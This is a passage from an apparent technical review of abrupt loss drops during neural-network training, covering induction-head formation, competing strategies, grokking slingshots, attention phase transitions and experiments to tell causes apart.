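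At first the transformers gave every token the same probability. The loss then fell quickly as they learned to use single-token frequencies, stayed almost flat for a long time, and fell quickly again when they switched to token pairs. At the second drop, the first layer was attending to the previous token and the second layer to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, as in an induction head. The loss of one-layer transformers never dropped a second time.

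Edelman and colleagues worked out the first training steps in a simplified model with two parts. One contains weights for how far back the first layer looks, and the other is a matrix that matches tokens in the second layer. With two possible tokens and no initial preferences, the first step strengthens correct matches about four times as much as incorrect ones. The update to the first layer is much less helpful. To leading order, the weight for looking back j − 1 positions in a sequence of t tokens grows in proportion to

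(t − j + 1)(t − j + 2) / 2

For 100 tokens, this is 5,050 for the current position, 4,950 for the previous one and 4,851 for the one before that. The current token therefore has a slight advantage, and the previous token does not stand out. Attention to the previous token becomes the strongest preference only after the second step, once the second layer has begun to match. As in Reddy's formula, the later part of the circuit must improve before the earlier part receives a useful signal.

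The evidence for this order is less clear in the full transformers. However, the theory also predicts that attention will temporarily favor tokens an odd number of positions back, although only the previous token is useful. The same pattern appeared in the transformers shortly before the second drop, which suggests that they learned in a similar way.

The simplified model also suggests why single-token counting can delay the induction head. If the first layer favours the current token and the second layer weights all tokens equally, the model counts single tokens. The early push on the first layer leads towards this incomplete solution. To test whether counting slowed learning, the researchers trained transformers on chains in which single-token frequencies carried no information. These transformers learned the pair solution much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

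This result may differ from Reddy's because the incomplete solutions train different parts of the network. Guessing a label from the list trains the classifier to read labels, which the induction head later needs. Counting single tokens encourages the first layer to attend to the wrong position. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the two tasks differ in other ways.

### Which heads make up the circuit in larger models?

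In language models, more heads take part than the two-head account requires. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes a small model's circuit of two previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token and two induction heads. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed such heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, three public models that each use about one billion parameters per token. OLMoE has seven billion parameters in total, while the other two use all of theirs for every token.

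Xu tested each model at eight to ten checkpoints on random tokens in the pattern A B … A. A head counted as an induction head if it attended from the second A to B at least 50 times as strongly as to an average position. The table shows how many billions of tokens each model had been trained on when it reached several milestones.

| Model | Induction first appears | Two thirds or more of the final heads | All final heads | End of training |
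|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 6 | 80 | 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 10 | 10 | 3,048 | 3,048 |
| OLMoE | 20 or earlier | 41 | 1,677 | 5,117 |

The function appeared within about the first 2% of training in Pythia and within 0.4% in OLMo and OLMoE, but the heads responsible for it kept changing. The overlap between the first and final circuits, measured as the heads they share divided by all the heads in either, was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 times the average attention to about 3 and 1, while another head rose from 25 to 165 times. In OLMo, the overlap was low because the circuit gained heads later, not because it lost early ones.

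The final circuits have only three or four heads by this test, so a single head can change the overlap considerably. The overlap still stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the cutoff from 30 to 100 times. Attention sinks, which are heads that attend mainly to the first token of a text, never dropped out of their group, so general instability in the measurements does not fully explain the turnover.

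A head that loses the induction pattern may still contribute to the circuit. Xu tested this by switching off groups of heads and measuring the change in accuracy on the random sequences. In Pythia, switching off the early heads that later lost the pattern lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed but did not lower it at the end of training, when these heads had become attention sinks. In OLMoE, switching off the heads that had lost the pattern still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points at the end. That model's two strongest early heads had begun to attend to the previous occurrence of the current token, which also helps to complete a repeated pattern.

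One OLMoE head attended to repeated tokens in this way throughout training but never showed the induction pattern. Removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with an average of 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Counting heads by their induction pattern can therefore miss some that matter for performance. The count also doesn't measure copying, which Singh and colleagues found to be a separate part of the circuit.

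The sizes of these effects are uncertain because accuracy on this test was only about 4 to 5% at the end of training. Xu used several sets of random heads for comparison, but had only one training run of each model and only one model in which faded heads remained useful.

Heads can join or leave a circuit during training, so a behaviour can appear before its final circuit has formed. Pythia could complete repeated patterns by about 6 billion tokens, but the last induction head in its final circuit didn't pass the test until 80 billion. A head that joins this late need not cause another visible jump, because other heads already perform the function. In these models, "one circuit with one onset" is a reasonable description of the behaviour's first appearance, but not of the particular heads behind it.

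The turnover also worsens the problem with measures built in hindsight. A researcher who identified OLMoE's induction heads at the end of training and traced only those heads back would miss the two that had the strongest induction pattern when the circuit first appeared.

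## What pushes a circuit to form, and what holds it back?

Each part of an induction head gets little useful gradient until the other parts work, yet language models trained on ordinary text repeatedly form the circuit. The reduction in loss that the finished circuit would bring drives them towards it, and the size of that reduction depends on the data and on the other solutions the network has already found.

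### The saving and the slope

This saving is the latent pressure introduced earlier. To define it exactly, let c stand for the parameters that make up the circuit, r for all the others, and c* for the values that c would have in the finished circuit. Then

latent pressure = L(c, r) − L(c*, r)

The unfinished parts receive only the gradient, ∂L/∂c.

The two-weight network, whose output is proportional to the product ab, shows the difference between pressure and slope. Its loss, ½(1 − ab)², falls to zero when the circuit is fully formed, so the pressure equals the current loss. The slope for each weight is the other weight times (1 − ab). The numbers below are for equal weights.

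| Each weight | Product ab | Latent pressure | Slope for each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.018 | 0.171 |

When both weights are 0.01, almost none of the possible reduction in loss has happened yet, but the slope of the loss with respect to each weight is close to zero. Raising one weight to 1 would raise the product only to 0.01, while raising both would raise it to 1. The pressure measures the effect of a large change in both weights together, whereas each slope measures the effect of a tiny change in one weight while the other stays fixed.

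Two networks can therefore have the same pressure but very different gradients. At the saddle point a = b = 0, the pressure is 0.5 and both slopes are zero. If a is 1 and b is 0, the output and pressure are the same, but the slope for b is 1, so learning starts at once.

Because the definition holds r fixed, it leaves out benefits that depend on changes elsewhere in the network. In grokking, for example, a general circuit is beneficial largely because it allows the weights of the memorized solution to shrink.

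### Data that favour reading from the context

The pressure to form an induction head depends on how often looking back through the text improves a prediction. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a 12-layer transformer and handwritten characters from the Omniglot dataset. Each training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and ended with a query image to classify. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorize the labels or read them from the context.

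In what the researchers called bursty sequences, the query's character and a second character each appeared three times in the context, so choosing the most common label didn't work. The other sequences contained randomly drawn characters. After training, the researchers tested the two methods separately. They tested reading from the context with two unfamiliar characters, randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1, and memorization with familiar characters that didn't appear in the context.

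A larger share of bursty sequences made the networks better at using the context and worse at memorizing. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same two effects, and the networks needed both burstiness and many characters to learn to use the context. Giving each character several possible labels also helped them learn this.

Greater variation among the images of one character also helped, which surprised the researchers because it made the task harder. The variation hindered memorization more than it hindered reading from the context. Data can thus favour a circuit by making another solution less effective, even if the circuit becomes no easier to learn.

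In these experiments all characters were equally common, and no network kept both abilities. Chan and colleagues then made some characters much more common than others, with the frequency of the character at rank x proportional to

1/x^α

When the skew exponent α is 0, all 12,800 characters are equally common. When α is 1, the ten most common account for about 29% of draws, and most others are very rare. Near α = 1, the networks memorized the common characters and used the context for unfamiliar ones. At higher values, they lost the ability to use the context. Natural languages have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training setup.

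Suitable data weren't enough on their own. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one item at a time, never learned to use the context when trained on the same data. The tests measured only behaviour, so they don't show whether the successful transformers used induction heads.

### How often pairs repeat, and how reliably

Aoyama and colleagues looked for induction heads directly and described repetition with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In the sequence

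A B C D E F A B E F

the last four tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B is not followed by C, and nothing follows the last F. Two of the four repeats are therefore reliable, which gives a reliability of 0.5.

The researchers generated text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and imposed chosen values of frequency and reliability on the second half of each 64-token sequence. They trained 60 two-layer models, one for each combination of ten frequencies and six reliabilities, and recorded the strongest induction-head attention in each. The models with and without induction heads fell on either side of a fairly clear boundary, which they fitted as

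reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

By this formula, a frequency of 1% requires a reliability of about 89%, a frequency of 10% requires 37%, and a frequency of 90% requires 16%. In the trained models, a reliability of 30% was enough for an induction head to form at a frequency of 10%. With a reliability of 10%, none formed at any frequency.

Reliability therefore matters more than frequency, and a rough calculation of the pressure suggests why. Suppose a model without an induction head gives the repeated continuation a probability q. If f is the frequency and R the reliability, learning the correct probability would save, per token,

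f × [R ln(R/q) + (1 − R) ln((1 − R)/(1 − q))]

For the same number of repeated pairs, the saving is much larger when predictions are infrequent but usually right than when they are frequent but usually wrong. When q = 0.01, a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90% give a saving of 0.38 nats. Swapping the two values reduces it to 0.13 nats.

The boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. In web text cut into pieces of 64 tokens, Aoyama and colleagues measured an average frequency of 17% and a reliability of only 7%, yet models trained on such pieces formed induction heads. Individual words may differ widely from the average. A rare surname, for example, probably repeats far more reliably than "the". In the generated text, every token had the same repetition rate, and the researchers leave open whether that is realistic.

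Other properties of the data mattered mainly near the boundary. A further experiment used text generated from artificial rules and varied three things: whether each token affected the next, whether tokens fell into categories with similar continuations, and how uneven the token frequencies were. With frequency and reliability both at 10%, no combination produced an induction head. With both at 90%, every combination in which each token affected the next produced one. With a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, only the combination with dependence between neighbouring tokens, categories and the skewed token frequencies of natural language did.

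The role of dependence between neighbouring tokens is less certain than this result suggests. Without this dependence, no head showed the induction attention pattern, even when both values were 90%. But other measures, including how well the model completed repeated pairs, did show partial induction-like behaviour. The researchers can't explain the disagreement. Imposing repetition also makes the tokens depend on one another, whatever rule generated them.

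Repetition seems to affect the strength of the circuit more clearly than its timing. When the researchers raised the share of natural text pieces with a repeated pair from 40% to 100%, attention rose more steeply after the onset (p = 0.002), but the onset didn't move significantly (p = 0.12). It had moved when they changed the batch size or the length of the texts. At 30%, no induction head formed. The comparison used only seven models, so repetition may still affect timing, and Zucchet and colleagues found that it made the jump come earlier in their tasks.

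### A structure that competes with another strategy

The clearest evidence on competing solutions in a language model comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), by Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues. They trained BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads come to specialize in grammatical relations. In a sentence about a bird that builds ugly nests, one head may connect "nests" with "ugly" and another with "builds". The researchers call this syntactic attention structure and measure it by how often the best head for each relation picks out the grammatically related word.

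The structure appeared abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss at around 20,000 to 30,000 steps. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at a grammar test that required it to prefer sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" to the same sentence with "himself". Both changes remained abrupt under continuous measures. They also remained abrupt when the researchers replaced the step count with the approximate distance the parameters had travelled, so unusually large optimizer steps don't explain them.

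To test whether the grammatical ability depended on the structure, the researchers added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically related words

A positive λ penalizes the structure and a negative λ encourages it. They trained three models for each treatment.

| Treatment of the structure | Prediction loss at 100,000 steps | Prediction loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar score at 100,000 steps | Grammar score at 300,000 steps |
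|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74% | 75% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67% | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75% | 76% |

With constant suppression, neither the structure nor the grammatical ability had a clear onset. When the researchers used other treatments to shift the structure's onset, the ability still followed it. This is good evidence that the structure, or something closely tied to it, is a precondition of the sudden improvement. Some grammatical ability doesn't require it, since the suppressed models still scored above the 50% expected from guessing.

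Encouraging the structure lowered the loss early in training but left the model with a much higher loss later. Among 25 publicly released BERT models trained from different seeds, the strength of the structure did not correlate significantly with either the loss or the grammar score, so comparing only finished models would not have revealed the structure's importance.

Suppression also revealed a competing strategy. The suppressed models had a steep fall in loss at about 6,000 steps, well before the structure normally appears, and for a while they predicted better than the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues think these models were using words from a wide stretch of text with little regard for grammar. The models' predictions improved first when they had long contexts, and their attention depended less on how close a word was.

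The effect of temporarily suppressing the structure with a penalty in the loss depended on when the penalty ended. Ending it after 3,000 steps made the structure appear sooner and more strongly than usual, and slightly lowered the loss at 100,000 steps, though this advantage had disappeared by 300,000. Ending it later delayed and weakened the structure, and if the suppression lasted long enough, the usual sharp rise never happened. The worst models came from ending the penalty at around 6,000 steps, while the alternative strategy was forming.

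The penalty may have affected more than grammar. Grammatically related words are often close together, so penalizing attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such an intervention can affect related factors.

### Rival solutions that share parts

Two solutions can also help each other while they compete. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found this in a two-layer transformer without ordinary neurons. Each sequence showed two labeled handwritten characters, followed by a query image of one of those characters. As in Chan and colleagues' experiments, each character kept the same label throughout training.

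The network first learned to read the answer from the context with an induction circuit. It later switched to a mixed strategy, using memorized knowledge to pick the query's label from the two in the context. The researchers tracked the change by swapping the two labels in test sequences. A network that relies on the induction circuit gives the swapped label, while one that uses the mixed strategy gives the label from training. Both strategies were present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the balance shifted towards the mixed strategy.

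Almost all the change took place in the first layer, where heads stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. The second layer hardly changed. When the researchers put its final weights into earlier checkpoints, every checkpoint after the initial plateau behaved as it had with its original weights. The same second-layer heads copied labels first for the induction circuit and then for the mixed strategy.

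When the researchers assigned labels at random in each sequence, only reading from the context could work, and the network stalled on a long plateau. When they kept the labels fixed, both strategies could work, and the network learned to read from the context quickly because the other strategy had helped to build a part that the induction circuit needed. Supplying a trained second layer from the start also removed the plateau with random labels.

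That second layer came from a network that had once used the context, so it might have kept something from that stage. To check, the researchers repeated the test with second layers from a network that had only ever been able to learn the mixed strategy. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not, probably because the later ones had become too specialized.

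A network that had fully learned the mixed strategy never learned to read from the context, even after the researchers switched it to data where both strategies worked. Singh and colleagues attribute this to competition. The mixed strategy already solved the task, so a finished induction circuit would have helped little. The second layer's specialization could also have contributed, and this experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

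They reproduced the main pattern with a small mathematical model. It has four adjustable vectors, a, b, c and d, and two errors:

E₁ = ‖a* ⊗ b* ⊗ c* − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

E₂ = ‖d* ⊗ b* ⊗ c* − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖²

loss = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

The stars mark the correct values, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. E₁ stands for reading from the context and E₂ for the mixed strategy. Both depend on b and c, which represent the second layer they share. The last term represents competition for the first layer by penalizing a and d when both are present. Because μ is positive, only the mixed strategy can bring the loss to zero.

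In the simulation, d had 160 entries and the other vectors had 20 each, which made the mixed strategy slower to learn. E₁ fell first, then rose again as d grew and pushed a back towards zero. Setting μ to zero let the faster strategy remain dominant permanently. This suggested that reading from the context would last in a real network if it worked as well as the competing strategy. When the researchers tested this by making the query image identical to the matching image in the context, the ability no longer faded. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer.

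### Can anyone measure the pressure before the onset?

Researchers can estimate the pressure on a circuit to form if they know in advance what it will compute. The formula for repeated pairs gives a rough figure from the data alone, before training. During a plateau, researchers could also combine the model's predictions with those of a hand-written copying rule and measure how far the loss falls. If nobody has identified the mechanism, they can estimate the pressure only afterwards, from the fall in loss at the onset. This estimate is imperfect because the rest of the network also changes during the plateau.

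Even an exact measurement of how much a circuit would reduce the loss wouldn't tell us when the circuit will form. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, a finished induction circuit could solve the task completely with either fixed or random labels, so an untrained network could reduce its loss by about the same amount in both cases. But the network learned quickly in one case and stalled in the other, because the second layer received different amounts of useful gradient while the first was unfinished.

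Strong pressure doesn't guarantee that a jump will come within a given amount of training. When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure in BERT models for too long, the models ended with a higher loss than the ordinary model. A better solution existed, but they didn't find it after the penalty ended. The gap in loss only approximates their latent pressure, because the structure might have lowered the loss by less in a network already adapted to another strategy. The boundary that Aoyama and colleagues found may also depend on the length of training. They trained each model on a billion tokens, and some of the models without induction heads might have formed them with more training.

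Weak pressure is more informative, but only about the circuit as a whole. If a finished circuit would barely reduce the loss, the gradient pushes only weakly toward completing it. Its parts may still form because another circuit uses them, as the second layer did under the mixed strategy. If a later change in the data makes the missing connection useful, the circuit might then appear much sooner than it would in an untrained network.

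## Can a single event set off the jump, and how would an experiment show it?

Steady training can produce a jump by itself, but events may still set off some of the jumps seen in practice. Timing alone is weak evidence of a trigger, because a long training run contains many small events and one will often fall close to the onset. The best evidence for a trigger comes from grokking without weight decay, where researchers have removed the suspected event and checked whether the onset changed.

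### Slingshots in grokking

Weight decay steadily pushes a network away from its memorized solution, but some networks generalize late even without it. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) studied what happens just before these networks generalize. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters on division modulo a prime number. The transformer fitted the training examples by about step 300, but its accuracy on new examples began to rise only after step 100,000.

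Training went through repeated cycles, which the researchers call slingshots. In each cycle, the weights of the last layer grew rapidly while the training loss was close to zero. Then the loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong again, and the weights stopped growing for a while. The network's internal representations hardly changed while the weights grew but changed quickly around the spike, and accuracy on new examples typically rose at that point. Without regularization, grokking occurred almost only when slingshots began.

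The researchers then tried to remove the slingshots. They used Adam, which divides a running average of each parameter's gradient, m, by the gradient's typical recent size, √v:

step = η · m / (√v + ε)

The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. When the researchers raised it to 10⁻⁵, the slingshots disappeared, and the network had still not generalized after 500,000 steps. With smaller values of ε, slingshots were more frequent and grokking came sooner.

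This result supports the idea of a trigger, but raising ε slows ordinary learning as well as preventing spikes. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁸, the step is half the learning rate when ε is 10⁻⁸ and about a thousandth of it when ε is 10⁻⁵, which is some 500 times smaller. The network may therefore have failed to generalize because its weights hardly changed.

Slingshots are also unnecessary when something else limits the weights. Thilak and colleagues got comparable generalization much sooner with weight decay, and without clear slingshots. Nanda and colleagues also saw grokking without slingshots in many of the one-layer transformers they trained with weight decay. They suspect that slingshots substitute for weight decay by favouring the simpler, general solution.

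### A rounding error behind the spikes

In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trace the spikes to the limited precision of computer arithmetic. At the usual 32-bit precision, adding a number far below 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. So once the correct answer's score leads all the others by more than about 16, its probability rounds to exactly 1 and its gradient becomes exactly zero. The wrong answers still receive tiny gradients.

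In exact arithmetic, the gradients with respect to the answers' scores add up to zero. When the correct answer's gradient is missing, the sum is no longer zero, and the last layer's weights drift in a common direction. The drift enlarges the layer's input features, larger features speed up the drift, and both grow exponentially. Eventually the correct answer's score lead over the other answers shrinks on some training examples, and the missing gradients reappear. Adam's denominator is tiny by then, so the next step is about 40 times larger than usual and makes the predictions almost random.

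The spikes disappeared when the researchers computed only the loss with 64-bit numbers, and also when they instead corrected the gradients to sum to zero again. These interventions are cleaner than raising ε because they don't change the optimizer's rule. In ordinary runs on modular division, each spike coincided with a sudden rise in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the spikes help the network by knocking it out of a poor solution, but this is an interpretation of the timing. Comparing how soon the same network generalizes with and without the spikes would settle whether they help.

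Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues (2024) that plain gradient descent would need about 10¹⁰⁰ steps to grok with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. If that is roughly right, some departure from ideal training must greatly shorten the wait.

Other results suggest that the spike may only repair damage done by rounding. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained networks on modular addition without weight decay. Generalization stopped when rounding set the correct answers' gradients to zero for a large share of the examples. Deliberately setting these gradients to zero had much the same effect. Using 64-bit numbers in the loss delayed the halt and let test accuracy rise further, except when the training set was small. Replacing the exponentials in the loss with a function that grows more slowly let the networks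 grok without weight decay even with a small training set.

Plausibly, rounding halts learning before the network generalizes, and a spike restarts it. The spike would then trigger the jump, but only in runs where nobody has fixed the rounding problem another way. This is an inference, because it combines evidence from different networks and tasks.

The same mechanism is unlikely to trigger the formation of induction heads, because it requires near-certain predictions on most of the training data. Induction heads form early, when a language model still predicts most tokens poorly. Liu and colleagues also found that small random batches prevented visible spikes in an image classifier, because some examples still had nonzero gradients throughout. In a language model with 110 million parameters, only about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero.

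### Learning-rate changes and longer steps

A sudden increase in the learning rate can destabilize training. If the loss near a minimum is ½λx², where λ is the curvature, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, so x grows in magnitude when ηλ is greater than 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, training is therefore unstable where the curvature exceeds 200. Doubling the learning rate lowers that limit to 100, which would destabilize a network with a curvature of 150 but not one with a curvature of 50.

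Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found this dependence in image classifiers trained on random batches. They measured the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient. The average across batches rose during training to about 2/η and stayed there. Raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size mid-run caused a spike in the loss only if the curvature had already reached that level. Near that level, a chance series of batches with unusually high curvature could also cause a spike. These events raised the loss temporarily, and the experiments did not test whether they brought on a new ability.

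In the language-model cases, few scheduled changes in training could have triggered the jump. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the only one that overlapped with the onset of induction heads was the initial rise in the learning rate. In the BERT models of Chen and colleagues, the learning rate rose for the first 10,000 steps and then fell linearly. The jump came at 20,000 to 30,000 steps, well after that switch, which was the schedule's only abrupt change.

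The optimizer's steps can still become longer for other reasons. If they were ten times their usual length for 1,000 steps, the parameters could travel as far as they normally do in 10,000 steps, and a gradual improvement would look ten times as fast when plotted against step count. The improvement would look gradual if it were plotted against distance travelled instead.

Chen and colleagues checked this by measuring how far the parameters were from zero, how far they were from their starting values, and the total length of their path. The jump stayed abrupt when plotted against each distance in all three runs, so longer steps don't explain it.

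The researchers could measure path length only between saved checkpoints, so their figure is approximate and leaves out any back-and-forth movement in between. The test also can't detect an event that changed the direction of the parameters' movement without lengthening the steps, as an unusual batch might. Chen and colleagues mention research suggesting that poorly chosen training settings may cause many abrupt changes. If so, the jump they observed could disappear with a different architecture or optimizer, even though no single event set it off.

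### Changes in the data or the objective

A change in the data can reverse an onset, as in Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments. It is harder to show that new data can start one. When Singh and colleagues changed the data for a network with a mixed strategy, the network didn't learn to read from the context. However, its existing solution already handled the new data. A fairer test would train two copies of the same checkpoint, one on the original data and one on data that the existing solution can't handle.

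Chen and colleagues came closest to an experimental switch in a language model by temporarily penalizing attention between related words. In the penalized runs, the structure appeared abruptly only if they removed the penalty early enough. Removing it made the structure possible but did not guarantee it, so the removal acted more like a missing precondition than a trigger. The jump also occurs in ordinary BERT training, which has no such penalty.

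### Random noise and barriers

Random batches could also cause a jump by pushing the parameters over a barrier. Behind a barrier, unlike at a saddle point, the loss rises in every direction before it falls, and small steps downhill lead back to where they started. Physicists describe escape from such a place with the Arrhenius law:

escape rate = A · e^(−B/T)

B is the height of the barrier, T the strength of the noise, and A a constant. If the barrier is ten times the noise strength, doubling the noise makes escape about 150 times as frequent. Farid found that language models stuck in a loop of repeated text follow this law, with the randomness of word choice as the noise. That result is about generating text and doesn't show whether training ever crosses a barrier in this way.

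The law implies that if the noise and the barrier stay the same, the chance of escape is the same at every step, however long the run has already gone on. An experiment can check this. Suppose the average wait is 10,000 steps. One run in a hundred would escape within about the first 100 steps. A run that had not escaped after 9,000 steps would still need another 10,000 on average, whereas a run making hidden progress would be nearly finished by then.

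For parity, the evidence is against a chance escape over a barrier, because none of the million networks that Barak and colleagues trained succeeded very early. Nanda and colleagues' modular-addition network had no batch noise that could have pushed it over one. Language models train on much more varied data, so these results don't rule out barriers there.

### Two competing attention patterns

Barriers are typical of first-order transitions, in which two separate solutions exist and the preferred one changes abruptly as some condition varies. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), Lavie, Fischer and colleagues found one in a network with a single attention layer. At each position in a random sequence, the network had to output the previous token. This is the function of a previous-token head, the first part of an induction circuit.

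The researchers calculated which of two attention patterns is more probable after the network has learned from a given number of training sequences, P. Uniform attention spreads equally over all positions, while copying attention concentrates on the previous position. Copying fits the data better but requires more specialized weights, which carry a penalty in the theory. Each additional sequence increases the benefit of a good fit, while the penalty stays the same.

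Invented numbers show how this can produce a sudden switch. Let uniform attention cost nothing and save nothing. Copying costs 300 units and saves one unit per training sequence. A halfway pattern costs 200 units but saves only a quarter of a unit per sequence. The net costs are then:

| Training sequences | Uniform | Halfway | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 150 | 100 |
| 300 | 0 | 125 | 0 |
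| 400 | 0 | 100 | −100 |

The best pattern changes from uniform to copying at 300 sequences. The halfway pattern is never the best and forms a barrier between the other two.

With softmax attention, the kind that ordinary transformers use, the real switch also came at about 300 sequences. Attention went from a uniform pattern to copying and the loss dropped abruptly, both in the theory and in networks trained with Adam. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the change had several stages. With very little data, the attention layer contributed almost nothing. As the data increased, uniform attention grew continuously from zero, which physicists call a second-order transition. The loss then levelled off, and with several hundred sequences the uniform pattern gradually gave way to copying.

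The horizontal axis in these results is the amount of training data, not training time. Each point is a separate network trained on a fixed set of sequences, so the switch near 300 doesn't show whether a network with 400 sequences learned to copy slowly or quickly. A change that is gradual as data increases can still be sudden during training. Gopalani and Hu's network used linear attention and still had a plateau followed by a sudden drop during training, although on another task.

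Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax transition gives no warning before the boundary. This applies to someone who trains a series of networks on more and more data and looks only at the results, but it doesn't rule out hidden progress within one run. Their formula also predicts where the boundary lies from the sequence length, vocabulary size and training settings.

Enough data is a precondition for the jump, but the 300th sequence isn't a trigger in any useful sense either, because any other sequence would have done as well. The theory also describes the preferred solution but not how training reaches it, and an optimizer could in principle remain stuck behind the barrier. Every run with softmax attention reached the preferred pattern, but some runs with linear attention settled elsewhere, and the researchers left those out of the comparison.

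### The local learning coefficient

The competition between a simple solution and a better-fitting one has a general form in singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. It measures the complexity of a solution by how much room there is around it. Take all the nearby parameter settings whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks too, roughly as

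volume ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When it is low, many small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss, and the solution counts as simpler under the theory.

In the two-weight network from the earlier example, the solutions lie along the curve ab = 1, and the settings with nearly the same loss form a strip along it. The strip's width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If the network had a single isolated solution with ordinary curvature in both directions, these settings would form an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1.

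With n training examples, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

nL + λ ln n

where L is its loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 20. The formula favours the simple solution up to about 9,100 examples and the complex one after that. Again, the switch happens as the amount of data grows.

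Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, instead tracked how the coefficient changed during training. To estimate it at a checkpoint, they moved the parameters randomly around their values at that checkpoint and measured how much the loss rose on average. A small rise means a low coefficient. They then divided the training of a small two-layer language model into stages according to when the estimate rose, fell or levelled off.

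This analysis split the change associated with induction heads into two stages. In the first, previous-token heads began to form, the loss fell only slightly and the coefficient decreased. In the second, the rest of the induction circuit formed, the loss fell further and the coefficient increased. This order fits the idea that the rest of the circuit depends on the first layer's output. It also complicates the search for a trigger, because an event might start one stage without starting the other.

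The decrease in the first stage is hard to explain, since a network building a new part might be expected to become more complex. Chen and colleagues saw a similar sequence in BERT with a different measure, the number of dimensions needed to describe the model's internal vectors. This number fell steeply just before the attention structure appeared, then rose between that point and the improvement in grammar. The resemblance may be a coincidence, given how different the models and measures are.

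The coefficient has a precise meaning at a minimum of the loss, but a network is usually not at one during training. The estimates are therefore best used to find changes that the loss doesn't show. Because the method is purely observational, it can't determine what caused a stage to begin.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Several experiments would give different results depending on what causes the jump.

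| Test | An outside event sets off the jump | Interdependent parts grow steadily | Noise carries training over a barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from a checkpoint on the plateau with a new data order | The jump moves or disappears if the event was in the data | The jump comes at nearly the same step | The copies jump at widely scattered steps |
| Remove the suspected event | The jump comes later or not at all | The timing hardly changes | The timing hardly changes unless the event added noise |
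| Clamp one part at its finished value | The jump still waits for the event | The jump comes sooner and may become smoother | The jump may come sooner, but still at a random time |
| Double the learning rate | The jump stays at the step of the event | The jump needs about half as many steps | The jump may need far fewer than half as many steps |
| Compare seeds with the same data order and schedule | The jump comes at the same step in every run | The step depends on the starting weights | The step varies widely, even with the same starting weights |

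Restarting a run from before its jump can help distinguish steady growth from a chance event. Suppose a run jumped at step 10,000, and many copies are restarted from step 8,000, each with a different data order. If the circuit's parts are growing steadily, nearly all the copies should jump close to step 10,000. If instead each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing a barrier, only about 8% of them will jump between steps 9,500 and 10,500. Barak and colleagues ran a similar experiment on parity, but from the beginning of training. None of the experiments described so far restarted a run from the middle of its plateau with new data.

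The choice of checkpoint matters, because an event can act long before its effect is visible. If the event happened at step 7,000, all the copies restarted from step 8,000 would jump together, just as they would if the circuit had grown steadily. Restarting from a series of checkpoints would show when the timing became fixed. The experimenter must also restore the optimizer's running averages, since resetting them would itself be an event. A new data order wouldn't remove a trigger that comes from the schedule or from rounding errors. Liu and colleagues saw slingshots even when every step used the full training set.

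Most experiments that remove a suspected trigger come from research on slingshots. A delay in the jump is hard to interpret if the removal also slows ordinary learning, as a larger ε does. Causing the same event much earlier in the plateau would be a useful second test. If the jump then comes earlier by the same amount, the event is probably sufficient. If nothing happens, the event may still be a trigger that works only after hidden progress.

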